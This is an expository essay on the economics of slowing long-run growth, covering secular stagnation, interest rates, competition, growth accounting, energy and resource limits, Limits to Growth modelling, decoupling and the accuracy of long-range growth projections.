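The end of the war seemed likely to prove Hansen right. More than 20 million soldiers and defence workers were about to look for new jobs in a labour market of about 60 million. But the recession of 1945 lasted only eight months, and by 1953 unemployment was below 3% (Fogel 2005, *Reconsidering Expectations of Economic Growth After World War II*). American GDP grew fivefold between 1950 and 1999. Economists still published almost as many articles about stagnation in the 1950s as in the 1940s.

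Hansen's forecast failed partly because he relied on projections that the American population would grow by only about 5 million in the 1940s. It grew by about 19 million, and by another 28 million in the 1950s. The baby boom restored a source of investment demand that he had thought was disappearing, so the postwar years were not really a test of what happens when population growth stops.

They did not test an economy with a small government either. Fogel points out that the stagnationists accepted that GDP might grow. The dispute was over whether preventing permanent unemployment required high government spending. Federal spending rose from about 3% of GDP in 1929 to about 17% in the mid-1950s, so a follower of Hansen could say that this spending had prevented permanent unemployment.

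### Summers and the natural rate of interest

Lawrence Summers, a former American Treasury secretary, revived the idea in a short speech, *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer* (2013). He was puzzled that inflation stayed low and unemployment was not unusually low before 2008, even though Americans had borrowed recklessly and house prices had soared. He was also puzzled that the economy did not catch up after the panic ended in 2009. He compared the crisis to a power cut. Output collapses when the electricity goes off, but once it is back on, factories should work overtime to make up the lost production.

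A large enough fall in the natural rate of interest would explain both puzzles. The natural rate is the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) at which people want to invest exactly as much as they would save at full employment. Summers suggested that it might have dropped to −2% or −3% by the mid-2000s. Central banks cannot push interest rates much below zero, because people would hold cash instead. With inflation at 1.5%, the lowest possible real rate is therefore about −1.5%. If the natural rate is −3%, borrowing remains too expensive even at an interest rate of zero.

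In a 2014 speech to business economists, Summers gave several reasons for such a fall:

- New technology companies needed little capital. WhatsApp was worth more than Sony but had required almost no investment.
- Equipment had become cheaper, so firms could buy it with less borrowing.
- The workforce was growing more slowly, as in Hansen's theory.
- Rich people and companies, who save more, were receiving a larger share of income.
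- Foreign governments were buying large amounts of safe American bonds.

Summers also cited Japan. In 1993, American officials debated whether it would grow by 3% or 4% a year, but it grew by barely 1%. Ageing weakens this evidence, because it accounts for most of the gap between Japan's growth and America's.

A better test compares countries before and after 2008. In normal times, an ageing population's extra saving lowers interest rates, which encourages investment. Once rates are stuck at zero, the extra saving only reduces spending. Consistent with this, Gauti Eggertsson, Manuel Lancastre and Summers found that ageing went together with slower growth only after 2008, as the American Economic Association's *Reviving the secular stagnation hypothesis* (2020) reports. However, some fast-ageing countries, such as Italy, also went through the euro-area debt crisis.

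Slow growth might also cause low interest rates. In *Short-Run Effects of Lower Productivity Growth*, Blanchard, Lorenzoni and L'Huillier argue that people had become less optimistic about future income. Households that expect smaller pay rises spend less now, and firms that expect fewer customers postpone investment. Demand is then weak until spending has adjusted to the new outlook, so the need for very low interest rates may be partly temporary.

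### How weak demand can lower capacity

A recession can do lasting damage, which economists call hysteresis. As Summers put it, "lack of demand creates its own lack of supply". Firms that cannot sell their products stop buying machines and may cut research. People who are out of work for years lose skills or stop looking for jobs. When demand recovers, the economy can produce less than it could have without the recession.

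By his figures, American output in 2014 was 10% below the capacity that forecasters had expected in 2007. Estimates of capacity had since fallen by half of that gap. Less capital explained most of this fall, less labour explained much of the rest, and slower growth in total factor productivity (TFP) contributed least.

Hysteresis can also strengthen the case for public spending. Summers used a Federal Reserve model to simulate five years of extra spending paid for by borrowing. In the simulation, the spending lowered government debt as a share of GDP in the long run because it prevented some of the damage to capacity. The result depends on the central bank keeping interest rates at zero until the economy is near full employment. Raising them earlier would cancel much of the boost.

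It is doubtful how much of the slowdown this explains. A 5% loss of capacity over seven years reduces growth by about 0.7 percentage points a year, but only during those seven years. American productivity growth had already slowed before the crisis. By 2019 unemployment had fallen to 3.5%, as low as in 1969, and interest rates were above zero, but productivity growth was still weak. A continuing shortage of demand is therefore an unlikely cause.

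### What higher interest rates since 2021 show

American inflation reached 9% in mid-2022. Spending had exceeded capacity, although expensive energy and disrupted supply chains also raised prices. The Federal Reserve lifted its interest rate from almost zero to more than 5% and kept it there from July 2023 to September 2024. Inflation had fallen to about 3% by then, so the real rate was above 2%. The economy kept growing, and unemployment stayed around 4%. If the natural rate had still been −2% or −3%, a real rate that high should have caused a deep recession.

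Interest rates have not returned to their old lows. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised its rate for the first time in three years (CBS News, *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high*, 2026). In October it kept the rate at 3.75–4% and described inflation as elevated and investment as robust (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026).

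Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* that many estimates of the American natural rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, after falling for decades. Economists infer this rate from how the economy behaves, so their estimates are imprecise. The cause of the rise is also uncertain. According to Brookings' summary of the study, news about government borrowing, AI or monetary policy does not explain it.

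Investment in AI could nevertheless plausibly push interest rates up. Unlike WhatsApp, data centres need a great deal of capital, and they are the kind of new outlet for investment that Hansen hoped for. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) concludes that this investment pushes rates up, but that weaker housing investment has offset the effect for now.

Summers has changed his mind, and by March 2023 he expected much higher interest rates on average in the years ahead. Bloomberg's *Summers, Blanchard Spar Over Long-Run Level of Interest Rates* (2023) reports that Olivier Blanchard was more guarded but agreed that a return to the lows before the pandemic was unlikely. Kenneth Rogoff (2024) wonders whether secular stagnation was "greatly overblown".

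The evidence since 2021 counts heavily against a permanent shortage of demand. It counts less against Hansen's original claim, because the American government has been borrowing about 6% of GDP a year, and demand might be too weak without that borrowing. It also does not show that demand was strong enough in the early 2010s.

American productivity picked up when demand strengthened, as it should have if weak demand had been holding it back. But in the euro area, productivity growth stayed poor even as unemployment fell to record lows after the pandemic, so strong demand alone is not enough to revive it.

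### Has competition weakened?

Hansen also blamed monopoly. Suppose a firm owns a machine with $100 of useful value left, and a new one would save it $60. If the firm has rivals, one of them will buy the new machine and cut prices, and the old machine will lose its value whatever the firm does. A monopolist can keep the old machine until it wears out, so new technology spreads more slowly and firms invest less.

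US markets have become more concentrated since Hansen's time, at least nationally. David Autor and colleagues found in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020) that between 1982 and 2012 the four largest firms' average share of sales rose from 38% to 43% in manufacturing industries and from 15% to 30% in retail. But local competition can increase even as national concentration rises. When a chain opens a branch in a town that had only one shop, the chain's national share grows and the town's shoppers have more choice.

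Mark-ups, the amounts by which prices exceed the cost of producing one more unit, seem to have risen as well. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger estimate that the average mark-up of listed American firms rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median hardly changed, so the rise came from firms with high mark-ups, which also gained market share. The size of the increase is disputed. Most of it disappears if marketing and management are counted as production costs.

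New firms fell from about 13% of American firms around 1980 to about 8% in the 2010s. Applications to start a business rose during the pandemic, from about 3.5 million in 2019 to 5.4 million in 2021, and have remained high, but many applicants never hire anyone.

None of this proves that competition has weakened, because efficient firms may be winning customers. Concentration can also raise productivity. Suppose one firm spends $100 making goods that it sells for $150, and another spends $100 making goods that it sells for $110. If $100 of labour and materials moves from the second firm to the first, the economy loses goods worth $110 and gains goods worth $150. Economists call this a gain in allocative efficiency. Productivity keeps rising this way only as long as the firms with high mark-ups keep expanding.

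### Two ways competition could slow innovation

Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), blame slower imitation. In their model, a leader and a follower compete in each market, and the follower sometimes learns the leader's technology. When the two are level, both innovate a lot because a small advance wins most customers. If knowledge spreads more slowly, leaders get further ahead. Followers then have less hope of overtaking them, outsiders have less reason to enter, and leaders can raise prices while innovating less.

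Akcigit and Ates fitted the model to American data and compared slower diffusion of knowledge with lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies and higher costs of entry. They found that slower diffusion was the dominant cause of the rise in concentration and the fall in entry. In support, they show that the firms with the most patents have been receiving a growing share of new ones. But their results concern changes since about 1980, so they do not show how much of the productivity slowdown after 2005 slower diffusion explains.

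Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and colleagues offer a different explanation in *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents* (2023). In their account, computers made it cheaper to run a business with many products or locations. The most efficient firms expanded, and productivity rose quickly while they replaced weaker ones. Later these firms increasingly competed with each other, which made innovation less profitable and slowed growth.

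For example, an efficient firm can make a product for $70 and an inefficient one for $100. An innovation that makes the product 10% better lets the innovator charge 10% more than its rival's cost. An efficient innovator earns up to $40 per unit against an inefficient rival ($110 − $70), but only $7 against an efficient one ($77 − $70). Once efficient firms are in every market, innovators earn the smaller profit in almost all of them.

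This model produces a burst of growth followed by a slump, which matches the American record after 1995 better than a steady decline in competition does. It also fits the finding that wages' share of income rose within the typical firm, which suggests its mark-up fell. Aghion and colleagues present the model as matching the direction of these changes, not their size.

The two theories have almost opposite implications. In Akcigit and Ates's model, leading firms innovate too little because they are safe from competitors, whereas in Aghion and colleagues' model they innovate less because competition between them has become tougher. Rules that help smaller firms copy the leaders would address slow imitation, but could make innovation even less rewarding where competition is already tough.

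Both theories were developed for the United States, but Europe's productivity slowed too. Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found that European markets did not become more concentrated the way American ones did, though other researchers disagree. It is therefore uncertain whether weaker competition within Europe explains the slowdown there. But if leading American firms innovate less, Europe has less new technology to adopt.

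### Dividing the slowdown among causes

In *Why is productivity slowing down?*, Goldin, Koutroumpis and colleagues (2022) tried to measure all the main explanations together. They asked whether each was large enough to matter, whether it began before productivity slowed, and whether it applied to many countries. The financial crisis cannot be the sole cause, because productivity began to slow before it.

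Their growth accounts compare roughly 1996–2005 with 2006–2017:

| Fall in labour productivity growth, percentage points a year | Total | TFP | Capital per hour worked | Workforce skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.07 | −0.09 |
| Germany | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| Japan | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| United Kingdom | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| United States | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.71 | −0.01 |

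Some of the large differences between countries depend on the choice of database. In another database, capital explains more than 20% of the French slowdown instead of 7%, and TFP explains almost 30% of the Japanese slowdown instead of none.

Manufacturing accounted for a substantial part of the slowdown in all five countries, from about a fifth in Britain to almost half in the United States. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the shift to services caused the slowdown.

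Goldin and colleagues then estimated how much particular causes contributed. For the United States, their figures imply roughly the following shares:

| Cause | Share of the US slowdown |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in capital per hour worked | 44% |
| Smaller gains in allocative efficiency | 28% |
| Measurement errors | 13% |
| Slower growth in trade | 13% |

The second figure follows from their estimate that allocative efficiency explains about half of the slowdown in TFP. The measurement errors come mostly from internet access, mobile phones and streaming. Trade matters because companies had raised productivity by spreading production across countries, and those gains faded as trade slowed. Goldin and colleagues call the trade estimate very uncertain and found it did not hold consistently across countries.

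These shares add up to almost 100%, but Goldin and colleagues could not divide the loss of capital between weak demand, tight credit, weaker competition and the shift towards software and other intangibles, so weak demand could account for a large part of the 44% or for very little. They also could not quantify how ageing and skills affect TFP. They found that research now seems to raise productivity less than it used to, but the shares in the table leave almost none of the slowdown for this to explain.

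### Why the shares cannot be added up

The table leaves so little room for other explanations because the causes it lists overlap. Slower TFP growth also reduces investment. With a capital share of one third, the 0.91-point fall in American TFP growth would eventually reduce capital's contribution by about 0.45 points, almost two thirds of the loss listed under capital. If that reduction is attributed to TFP, slower TFP growth explains about 85% of the American slowdown instead of 57%, and independent weakness in investment explains only about 16%.

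Trade and allocative efficiency overlap too, because trade raises productivity partly by moving output to more productive firms. And if slower imitation discourages research, one study may attribute the lost growth to competition and another to ideas.

Combining separate studies makes the problem worse, because they often explain different things. Vollrath attributes 0.8 percentage points of the fall in GDP per capita growth after 2000 to smaller families and ageing. Goldin and colleagues estimate what slowed growth in output per hour after 2005, which does not depend directly on how many people work. Fernald and colleagues attribute much of that slowdown to the end of the computer boom, and the model of Aghion and colleagues describes one way such a boom could end. Adding the effects from these last two studies would count the same lost growth twice.

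## Do energy and the environment set a ceiling on output?

The forecasters who fitted S-curves to national income never identified which resource would run out. Physicists and environmental researchers have tried to, and many start with energy because all production uses it.

### How long can energy use keep growing?

World energy use has typically grown by 2–3% a year over the past century and is now about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts). In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy (2022) extends this trend at 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. After about 400 years of growth at that rate, people would need more power than all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides.

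Heat would become a problem sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it comes from coal or from nuclear fusion. The Earth loses heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. Murphy estimates the surface temperature T, in kelvins, as:

T = ((S + p) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of the disc it presents to the sun. The waste heat p, measured in the same way, was only about 0.1 watts in 2000. σ is a physical constant, and the 33 degrees stand for the greenhouse effect. The formula gives these results if energy use rises tenfold per century:

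| Year | Waste heat, watts per square metre | Warming from waste heat alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 1 | 0.07 °C |
| 2200 | 11 | 0.7 °C |
| 2300 | 110 | 7 °C |
| 2400 | 1,100 | 54 °C |

The surface would reach the boiling point of water a few decades after 2400. Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway, but its output cannot exceed the sunlight that arrives.

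Murphy expects energy use to peak or level off long before temperatures reach those in the table, and its growth has already weakened over the past fifty years. If energy use grew at 1% a year, reaching those temperatures would take more than twice as long. The calculation shows only that energy use cannot grow exponentially for many more centuries.

### From limited energy to limited output

A limit on energy use does not by itself limit GDP, because people can produce more value with the same energy. A ceiling requires a second limit, a minimum amount of energy per dollar of output:

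highest possible output = maximum energy use / minimum energy per dollar

The world now uses about 6 megajoules of energy per dollar of output. If energy use stayed constant and output grew by 2% a year, that figure would fall to 0.8 megajoules after a century. After 500 years it would be 300 joules, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for half a minute. If output instead grew linearly, by 2% of its present level each year, it would be eleven times as large after 500 years, and each dollar of output would still take more than half a megajoule.

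Economists who see no ceiling reply that GDP measures value, and that statisticians count better quality as more output. A more effective medicine or a better computer program can be worth more without using more energy. People also spend a larger share of their income on services as they get richer.

Murphy accepts this but doubts that it can continue forever. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Services could still grow, but he finds the consequences implausible. If physical goods make up half of the economy when their output stops growing, and total output keeps rising tenfold per century, physical goods would be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would be almost free even though everyone needs them and their supply is fixed, so one person could buy all of it and raise the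 price.

He therefore expects the physical share to stop falling at some point. If it stopped at 25%, the figure he uses as an illustration, total output could double once more before levelling off.

Murphy is probably right that scarce necessities would not become almost free, but a higher price for them need not stop growth in the rest of the economy. Suppose people always spend half their income on a fixed quantity of physical goods, while the output of everything else grows by 2.3% a year. Statisticians weight each part of the economy by its share of spending, so real GDP grows by about 1.15% a year, with no ceiling.

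Output will level off only if other things are such poor substitutes for physical goods that the physical share of spending rises towards 100%. The arithmetic is the same as for Baumol's stagnant services. A rising share of household budgets going to food, energy and materials would be the warning sign. Food's share has so far fallen, from more than 40% of the average American household's spending in 1901 to about 13% today. This is only weak reassurance, because the food supply grew throughout that time.

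### How "The Limits to Growth" produces a collapse

Energy is only one possible limit, and several limits can interact. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Randers and Meadows, 1972), a report for an international group called the Club of Rome, explored these interactions with a computer model called World3. The model simulates population, industry, farming, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

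Two feedback loops drive growth in the model. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output to invest in further factories. Industry also uses up resources, and the remaining deposits are harder to extract. According to Turner's *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014), extraction takes 5% of capital while at least half of the original resources remain, but 50% once only 30% remain.

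To see why this can make industry shrink, suppose an economy has 300 units of capital, of which 5% wears out each year. Every three units used outside extraction produce one unit of output, and people invest a quarter of that output.

| Share of capital used for extraction | Output | Investment | Wear and tear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 23.8 | 15 |
| 40% | 60 | 15.0 | 15 |
| 50% | 50 | 12.5 | 15 |

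Above 40%, investment no longer replaces the capital that wears out. Industry then declines, and in World3 farming and health care decline with it because they depend on industrial products.

In *The Limits to Growth*, output collapses instead of levelling off because people respond too late. Pollution may take decades to harm health, and a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after families become small enough to stabilise it. The book compares acting on such delayed information to driving blindfolded on a passenger's directions, which is safe only at low speed.

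Removing one limit leads to another:

| Assumptions in the 1972 runs | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Also recycling, and pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of farmland |
| Also twice the crop yields | Pollution |
| Also fully effective birth control | All three together |

Doubling the resources helps little because consumption grows exponentially. The standard run starts with enough resources to last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, that supply lasts about 71 years, and twice as much lasts about 92.

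But technology can also improve exponentially. If the resources needed per unit of output fall by 2% a year, resource use grows by only 1% a year and the original stock lasts about 125 years. The 1972 runs instead assumed one-off improvements, such as a cut in resource use per unit of output to a quarter in 1975, and growth in output eventually outweighed them. Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen, another American economist, also objected that the model has no prices. Scarcity makes a resource more expensive, which gives firms a reason to use less of it or find a substitute.

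### Half a century of tests

Meadows and colleagues wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", but also that without major changes, growth in population and industry would certainly stop within a century. Other researchers have therefore compared the model's outputs with what actually happened.

Turner (2008) found that data for 1970–2000 fitted the standard run well. His 2014 paper put the start of collapse at about 2015, when industrial output per person would begin to fall sharply. The economist John Quiggin (2014), in *Is global collapse imminent?*, rejected this and offered to admit his error in 2016 if he was wrong, but the sharp fall did not occur.

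*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared a 2004 version of the model with ten data series that ended between 2015 and 2020. A scenario in which technology improves by 4% a year and output eventually declines without collapsing matched seven of the ten, the most of any scenario. A scenario with doubled resources and a pollution crisis matched six, the standard run four and a stabilised world three. Several scenarios could match the same series. As Herrington points out, the scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so the data could not show which one the world was following. A good fit up to 2020 is therefore also little evidence of a coming decline, since simply extending past growth would have matched most of the data too.

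In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) used a computer to adjust up to 35 of the model's parameters to fit eight data series. This reduced the overall error by 18%, and the recalibrated model showed a collapse from resource depletion between 2024 and 2030. The researchers warned that the timing was unreliable, partly because they had to use fossil fuel consumption to represent all non-renewable resources.

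Some of the new values are hard to believe. The procedure raised labour force participation from 75% to 102%, and the delay before pollution has an effect from 20 years to 116. The fit for resources, food and human welfare got worse. This suggests that some parameters were compensating for faults elsewhere in the model.

Warm (2026), in *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, reran this version. Warm believes the world is close to its limits, but found that the industrial slump the model projected by 2025 had not happened. He then raised the assumed stock of resources by about a fifth, which made the model match world motor vehicle production and delayed the projected decline. If researchers can enlarge the stock whenever a projected decline does not happen, the model is very hard to refute.

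World3's structure has also drawn criticism. The model has about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, and treats everything from coal to diamonds as a single resource. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) calls it "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument", while agreeing that exponential growth cannot last. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites a 1976 study that found the model so sensitive to some parameters that the modellers had to tune them to get the published results.

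Defenders answer that most runs end in collapse under many different assumptions, as *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports. But these runs all use the same basic equations, so their agreement cannot show that the equations are right.

### Is output separating from energy, materials and emissions?

Output can separate (or "decouple") from resource use in two ways. In relative decoupling, resource use grows more slowly than GDP. In absolute decoupling, it falls while GDP grows. The world as a whole has achieved only the first, as these rounded figures from international statistics show:

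| World, 1970–2024 | Increase |
|---|---|
| GDP, adjusted for inflation | about 5-fold |
| Materials extracted | about 3.5-fold |
| Energy use | about 3-fold |
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | about 2.5-fold |

Murphy's earlier post on Do the Math, *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), says that world output and energy use grew at about the same rate in the first half of the twentieth century. His 2022 article puts the long-run decline in energy used per dollar of output at 1.1% a year. The International Energy Agency estimated a decline of about 1% in 2024 and 1.8% in 2025. At these rates, output could grow by only 1–2% a year if energy use stayed constant.

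The United States used slightly less energy in 2024 than in 2000, while its GDP grew by about two thirds. The Global Carbon Project counted 35 countries whose emissions fell over the decade to 2024 while their economies grew, twice as many as a decade earlier. But it expected world emissions from fossil fuels to rise by 1.1% in 2025, to a record 38.1 billion tonnes.

Part of the fall in rich countries' emissions comes from importing goods they used to make. Helmut Haberl, Dominik Wiedenhofer and colleagues reviewed 835 studies in 2020 and found that emissions had fallen in some rich countries even when researchers included those from producing imported goods, though by less. Absolute decoupling from materials and energy, in which output grows while their use falls, was rare.

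Decoupling has also been slow compared with climate targets. Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel found in 2023 that emissions, including those from imports, had fallen while output grew in 11 of 36 rich countries. At the rates those 11 had reached, cutting emissions by 95% would take more than 220 years on average. Countries could cut emissions faster by changing their energy sources, so emissions are a less permanent constraint on output than energy itself.

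### Theories that tie output to energy

Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr argued in *Accounting for Growth* (2005) that energy explains much of what economists attribute to total factor productivity (TFP). They measured useful work, the energy that moves vehicles, drives machines or heats materials after losses in engines and furnaces. Useful work grew much faster than fuel use because engines and power stations became more efficient. When they added it to capital and labour, their model reproduced American GDP from 1900 to the mid-1970s with almost no unexplained residual.

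If useful work drives growth, growth should slow when gains in efficiency run out. But the close fit between Ayres and Warr's model and GDP does not prove that useful work drives growth, since a growing economy also demands more useful work. Spending on energy is usually less than a tenth of GDP, so in standard theory a 1% cut in energy use lowers output by less than 0.1%. Ayres and Warr reject this reasoning because firms cannot freely replace energy with labour or machines. After the mid-1970s, however, GDP grew somewhat faster than their model implied, whereas a tightening energy limit would have made it grow more slowly.

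Garrett (2015), in *Long-run evolution of the global economy*, proposes a much stricter link. Garrett, an atmospheric scientist, defines the world's wealth as all the output it has ever produced, adjusted for inflation, and finds that energy use is proportional to it:

energy use = 7.1 milliwatts × accumulated output in 2005 dollars

Between 1970 and 2010 this ratio typically varied by only about 1%, while yearly output more than tripled. Garrett concludes that wealth cannot decouple from energy, because people need energy to maintain everything they have built up.

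If the relation is a law, output depends on the yearly increase in energy use and would fall to zero if energy use stopped growing. To produce $50 trillion a year, the world would have to raise its energy use by about 0.36 terawatts every year, or roughly 2% of the 2010 level.

The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. Accumulated output changes slowly, and both it and energy use grew by about 1.9% a year, so their ratio would have stayed nearly constant whatever the reason. Critics have made a similar objection about correlation, and Garrett replies that he observed the constant ratio and did not derive it from a correlation. But the ratio has since drifted. If it had stayed constant, energy use would have grown by more than 2% a year after 2010, whereas common statistics show 1.5% or less.

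### Has a physical limit already slowed growth?

The strongest evidence for an energy limit comes from the 1970s. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973–74, just as growth slowed across the rich world, and William Nordhaus found in *Retrospective on the 1970s Productivity Slowdown* (2004) that American productivity slowed most in energy-intensive industries. But oil prices fell by about half in 1986, and American productivity growth stayed low for another nine years. Oil became much cheaper again after 2014, and productivity growth did not revive strongly in the following five years.

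Warm's article treats the more recent decline in German industrial production, under way since 2017–18, partly as a sign of resource limits. The loss of Russian gas and Chinese competition in cars are more direct explanations, and neither depends on the world running out of energy.

Climate change may become a larger drag on growth. Estimates of the damage by 2100 range from a few per cent of world GDP to more than 20%. A 20% loss spread over 75 years would reduce growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year. This serious loss would lower the path of income but not necessarily create a ceiling. Very high warming could do more damage, and economists have no comparable experience on which to base an estimate.

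### A ceiling by choice

A society could also decide to stop growing before environmental limits force it to. In 1972, Meadows and colleagues simulated such a world, in which births equal deaths and, from 1990, firms invest only enough to replace worn-out capital. With recycling and pollution control, average income settles at about $1,800 per person, three times the world average at the time and half the American average. When they started a similar set of policies in 2000 instead of 1975, the simulated world could no longer sustain a stable state.

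*Prosperity Within Limits?* (Chancel, Mohren and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Global Justice Project, sets out a scenario in which all countries reach a GDP per capita of €60,000 by 2100, at 2025 prices. This is close to the level of the richest countries today. The poorest regions grow by 3–4% a year and the richest by 0–0.5%. Average working hours worldwide halve to about 1,000 a year, people eat much less red meat, and spending shifts towards education and health. With a fast move to clean energy, warming stays just below 2 °C. In two alternative scenarios with higher output, it exceeds 4 °C.

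Those alternatives also lack the fast move to clean energy, so the gap does not measure the effect of lower growth alone. The researchers exclude large-scale carbon dioxide removal by machines, which they consider too speculative. If it became cheap, the same climate target would allow more output. In their results, income alone does not determine warming, since a world at €60,000 per person with the changes in diet and spending can end up cooler than one at €15,000 without them.

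Some rich countries have already grown as slowly as 0–0.5% a year. GDP per capita in Britain, France and Japan grew by only about 0.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, mainly because productivity growth was weak. In the scenario, productivity keeps rising but people work fewer hours. If people in a rich country gradually cut their working time from 1,600 hours a year now to 1,000 by 2100, output per hour has to grow by about 0.6–1.1% a year to produce this growth, and they take more than half of the gain as free time.

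## How accurate have long-range growth projections been?

Governments need to know roughly how rich their countries will be in 2050 to plan pensions, public debt and climate policy, so economists project growth decades ahead. Most economists expect income in rich countries to keep rising by 1–2% a year. The weight these projections deserve depends on their assumptions and on how accurate earlier ones were.

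### Three ways to project income

Structural models use growth accounting to project future growth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, projects the labour force, capital and total factor productivity (TFP), and combines them in what it calls a Solow-type growth model (CBO, 2025).

The OECD uses a similar method for 139 countries, which Guillemette (2025), in *OECD global long-run economic scenarios*, describes in detail. It has three main parts:

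- **Employment** follows from United Nations population projections and trends in the share of each age group that works.
- **Capital** moves gradually towards 3.4 times yearly output.
- **Labour efficiency**, the part of output per worker that capital does not explain, rises by 1% a year everywhere through technical progress. Countries behind the United States also close part of the gap each year, typically about 1.3% of it.

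If a country has recently grown faster or slower than these rules imply, the OECD carries the difference forward but halves it about every six years. The OECD assumes that, apart from climate damage, labour efficiency grows by 1% a year in the long run, which is roughly the average for large rich economies over the past thirty years. Before 2019 it assumed 1.5%. Over 75 years, that change alone lowers projected output per worker by almost a third.

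Statistical models describe patterns in past income without explaining them. Richard Startz, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has used such a model to project growth a hundred years ahead, and so have Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson.

Researchers can also ask experts for their best guess and a plausible range. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus compared an expert survey with a statistical model in *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (2018). Their main estimate was that world income per person would grow by 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

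### What a century of data implies

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-Run Growth Dynamics*, used GDP per capita in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They divided each country's income into two parts:

log of income = common trend + country's distance from the trend

The common trend closely follows average income in the OECD, and its growth rate can drift. The typical country takes about 230 years to close half the gap between its current and usual positions relative to this trend, and the United States takes about 410.

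Projecting growth for many countries together prevents some absurd results. When Müller and his colleagues extrapolated from each country's own history, they projected that South Korea's income per person would exceed six times the American level within a century.

The ranges are still very wide. There is about a two-thirds chance that American growth will fall within these:

| United States | Average growth a year | Income at the end (today = 1) |
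|---|---|---|
| Next 50 years | 0.6–2.7% | 1.3–3.8 |
| Next 100 years | 0.7–2.6% | 2–13 |

Growth close to zero lies outside these ranges but is not very unlikely. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, American growth has about a 12% chance of averaging less than 0.5% a year over the next century and about a 5% chance of averaging zero or less.

More than a century of data contains little information about long-run growth. After Müller and colleagues removed fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, only 17 numbers remained for each country with a full record. That is too few to estimate well how much the common growth rate drifts, so the researchers had to rely on their own judgement. They give a two-thirds probability that the common trend over the next century will be between 0.9% and 2.7% a year. The range narrows to 1.3–2.6% if they assume 50% less drift, and widens to 0.5–2.9% if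 they assume 50% more.

They also tested the model by pretending to make forecasts in 1977, 1987 and 1997 for periods of 20 to 40 years. In all six tests, the common trend grew more slowly than the middle forecast, though always within the two-thirds range. Because the periods overlap, these results largely reflect the same slowdown. The 1977 forecasts were also too optimistic about how individual countries would do relative to the trend, and about half of the countries fell in the lowest quarter of their predicted ranges.

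### What current projections assume

Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, collected projections from governments, banks, universities and international organisations. They compared average growth in GDP per capita from 2025 to 2050, or to an earlier end date where a projection stopped sooner:

| % growth a year | Actual, 2000–2019 | Average projection | Range of projections |
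|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 1.4–1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9–1.7 |
| United States | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.9–2.1 |
| Europe | 1.2–1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8–2.0 |
| Japan | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.4–1.8 |
| South Korea | 3.4 | 1.6 | 0.7–3.1 |

Liu and McKibbin conclude that growth in advanced economies will slow because of ageing, weaker technological progress, less investment and smaller gains in schooling. Yet the average projection is about the same as actual growth in 2000–2019, a period that includes the financial crisis. For Japan, the average projection is much higher than actual growth in that period. Most forecasters therefore expect growth to stay slow but not to fall further towards zero.

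The agreement among the projections is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. Most use similar models, and some borrow from each other or from the same source. For example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology matched their baseline to the OECD's, and two American government agencies drew on work by the same consultancy, Oxford Economics.

Liu and McKibbin also made their own projections with G-Cubed, a model that divides the world into 18 regions and each economy into six sectors, linked by trade and investment. They still had to supply the rate of productivity growth, and took 1.4% a year for the United States from CBO. They assumed that other advanced economies would not catch up any further. They then changed one assumption at a time:

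| GDP per capita, % growth a year, 2025–2050 | No further ageing | Main projection | Main projection with a boost from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Western Europe | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Japan | 2.1 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| South Korea | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

Ageing halves Japan's growth but makes little difference in the United States. In the last column, productivity growth gradually rises to 2% a year by 2030. Liu and McKibbin chose that rate to illustrate a return to the historical American average, not as an estimate of what AI can do. Most of the other projections leave AI out.

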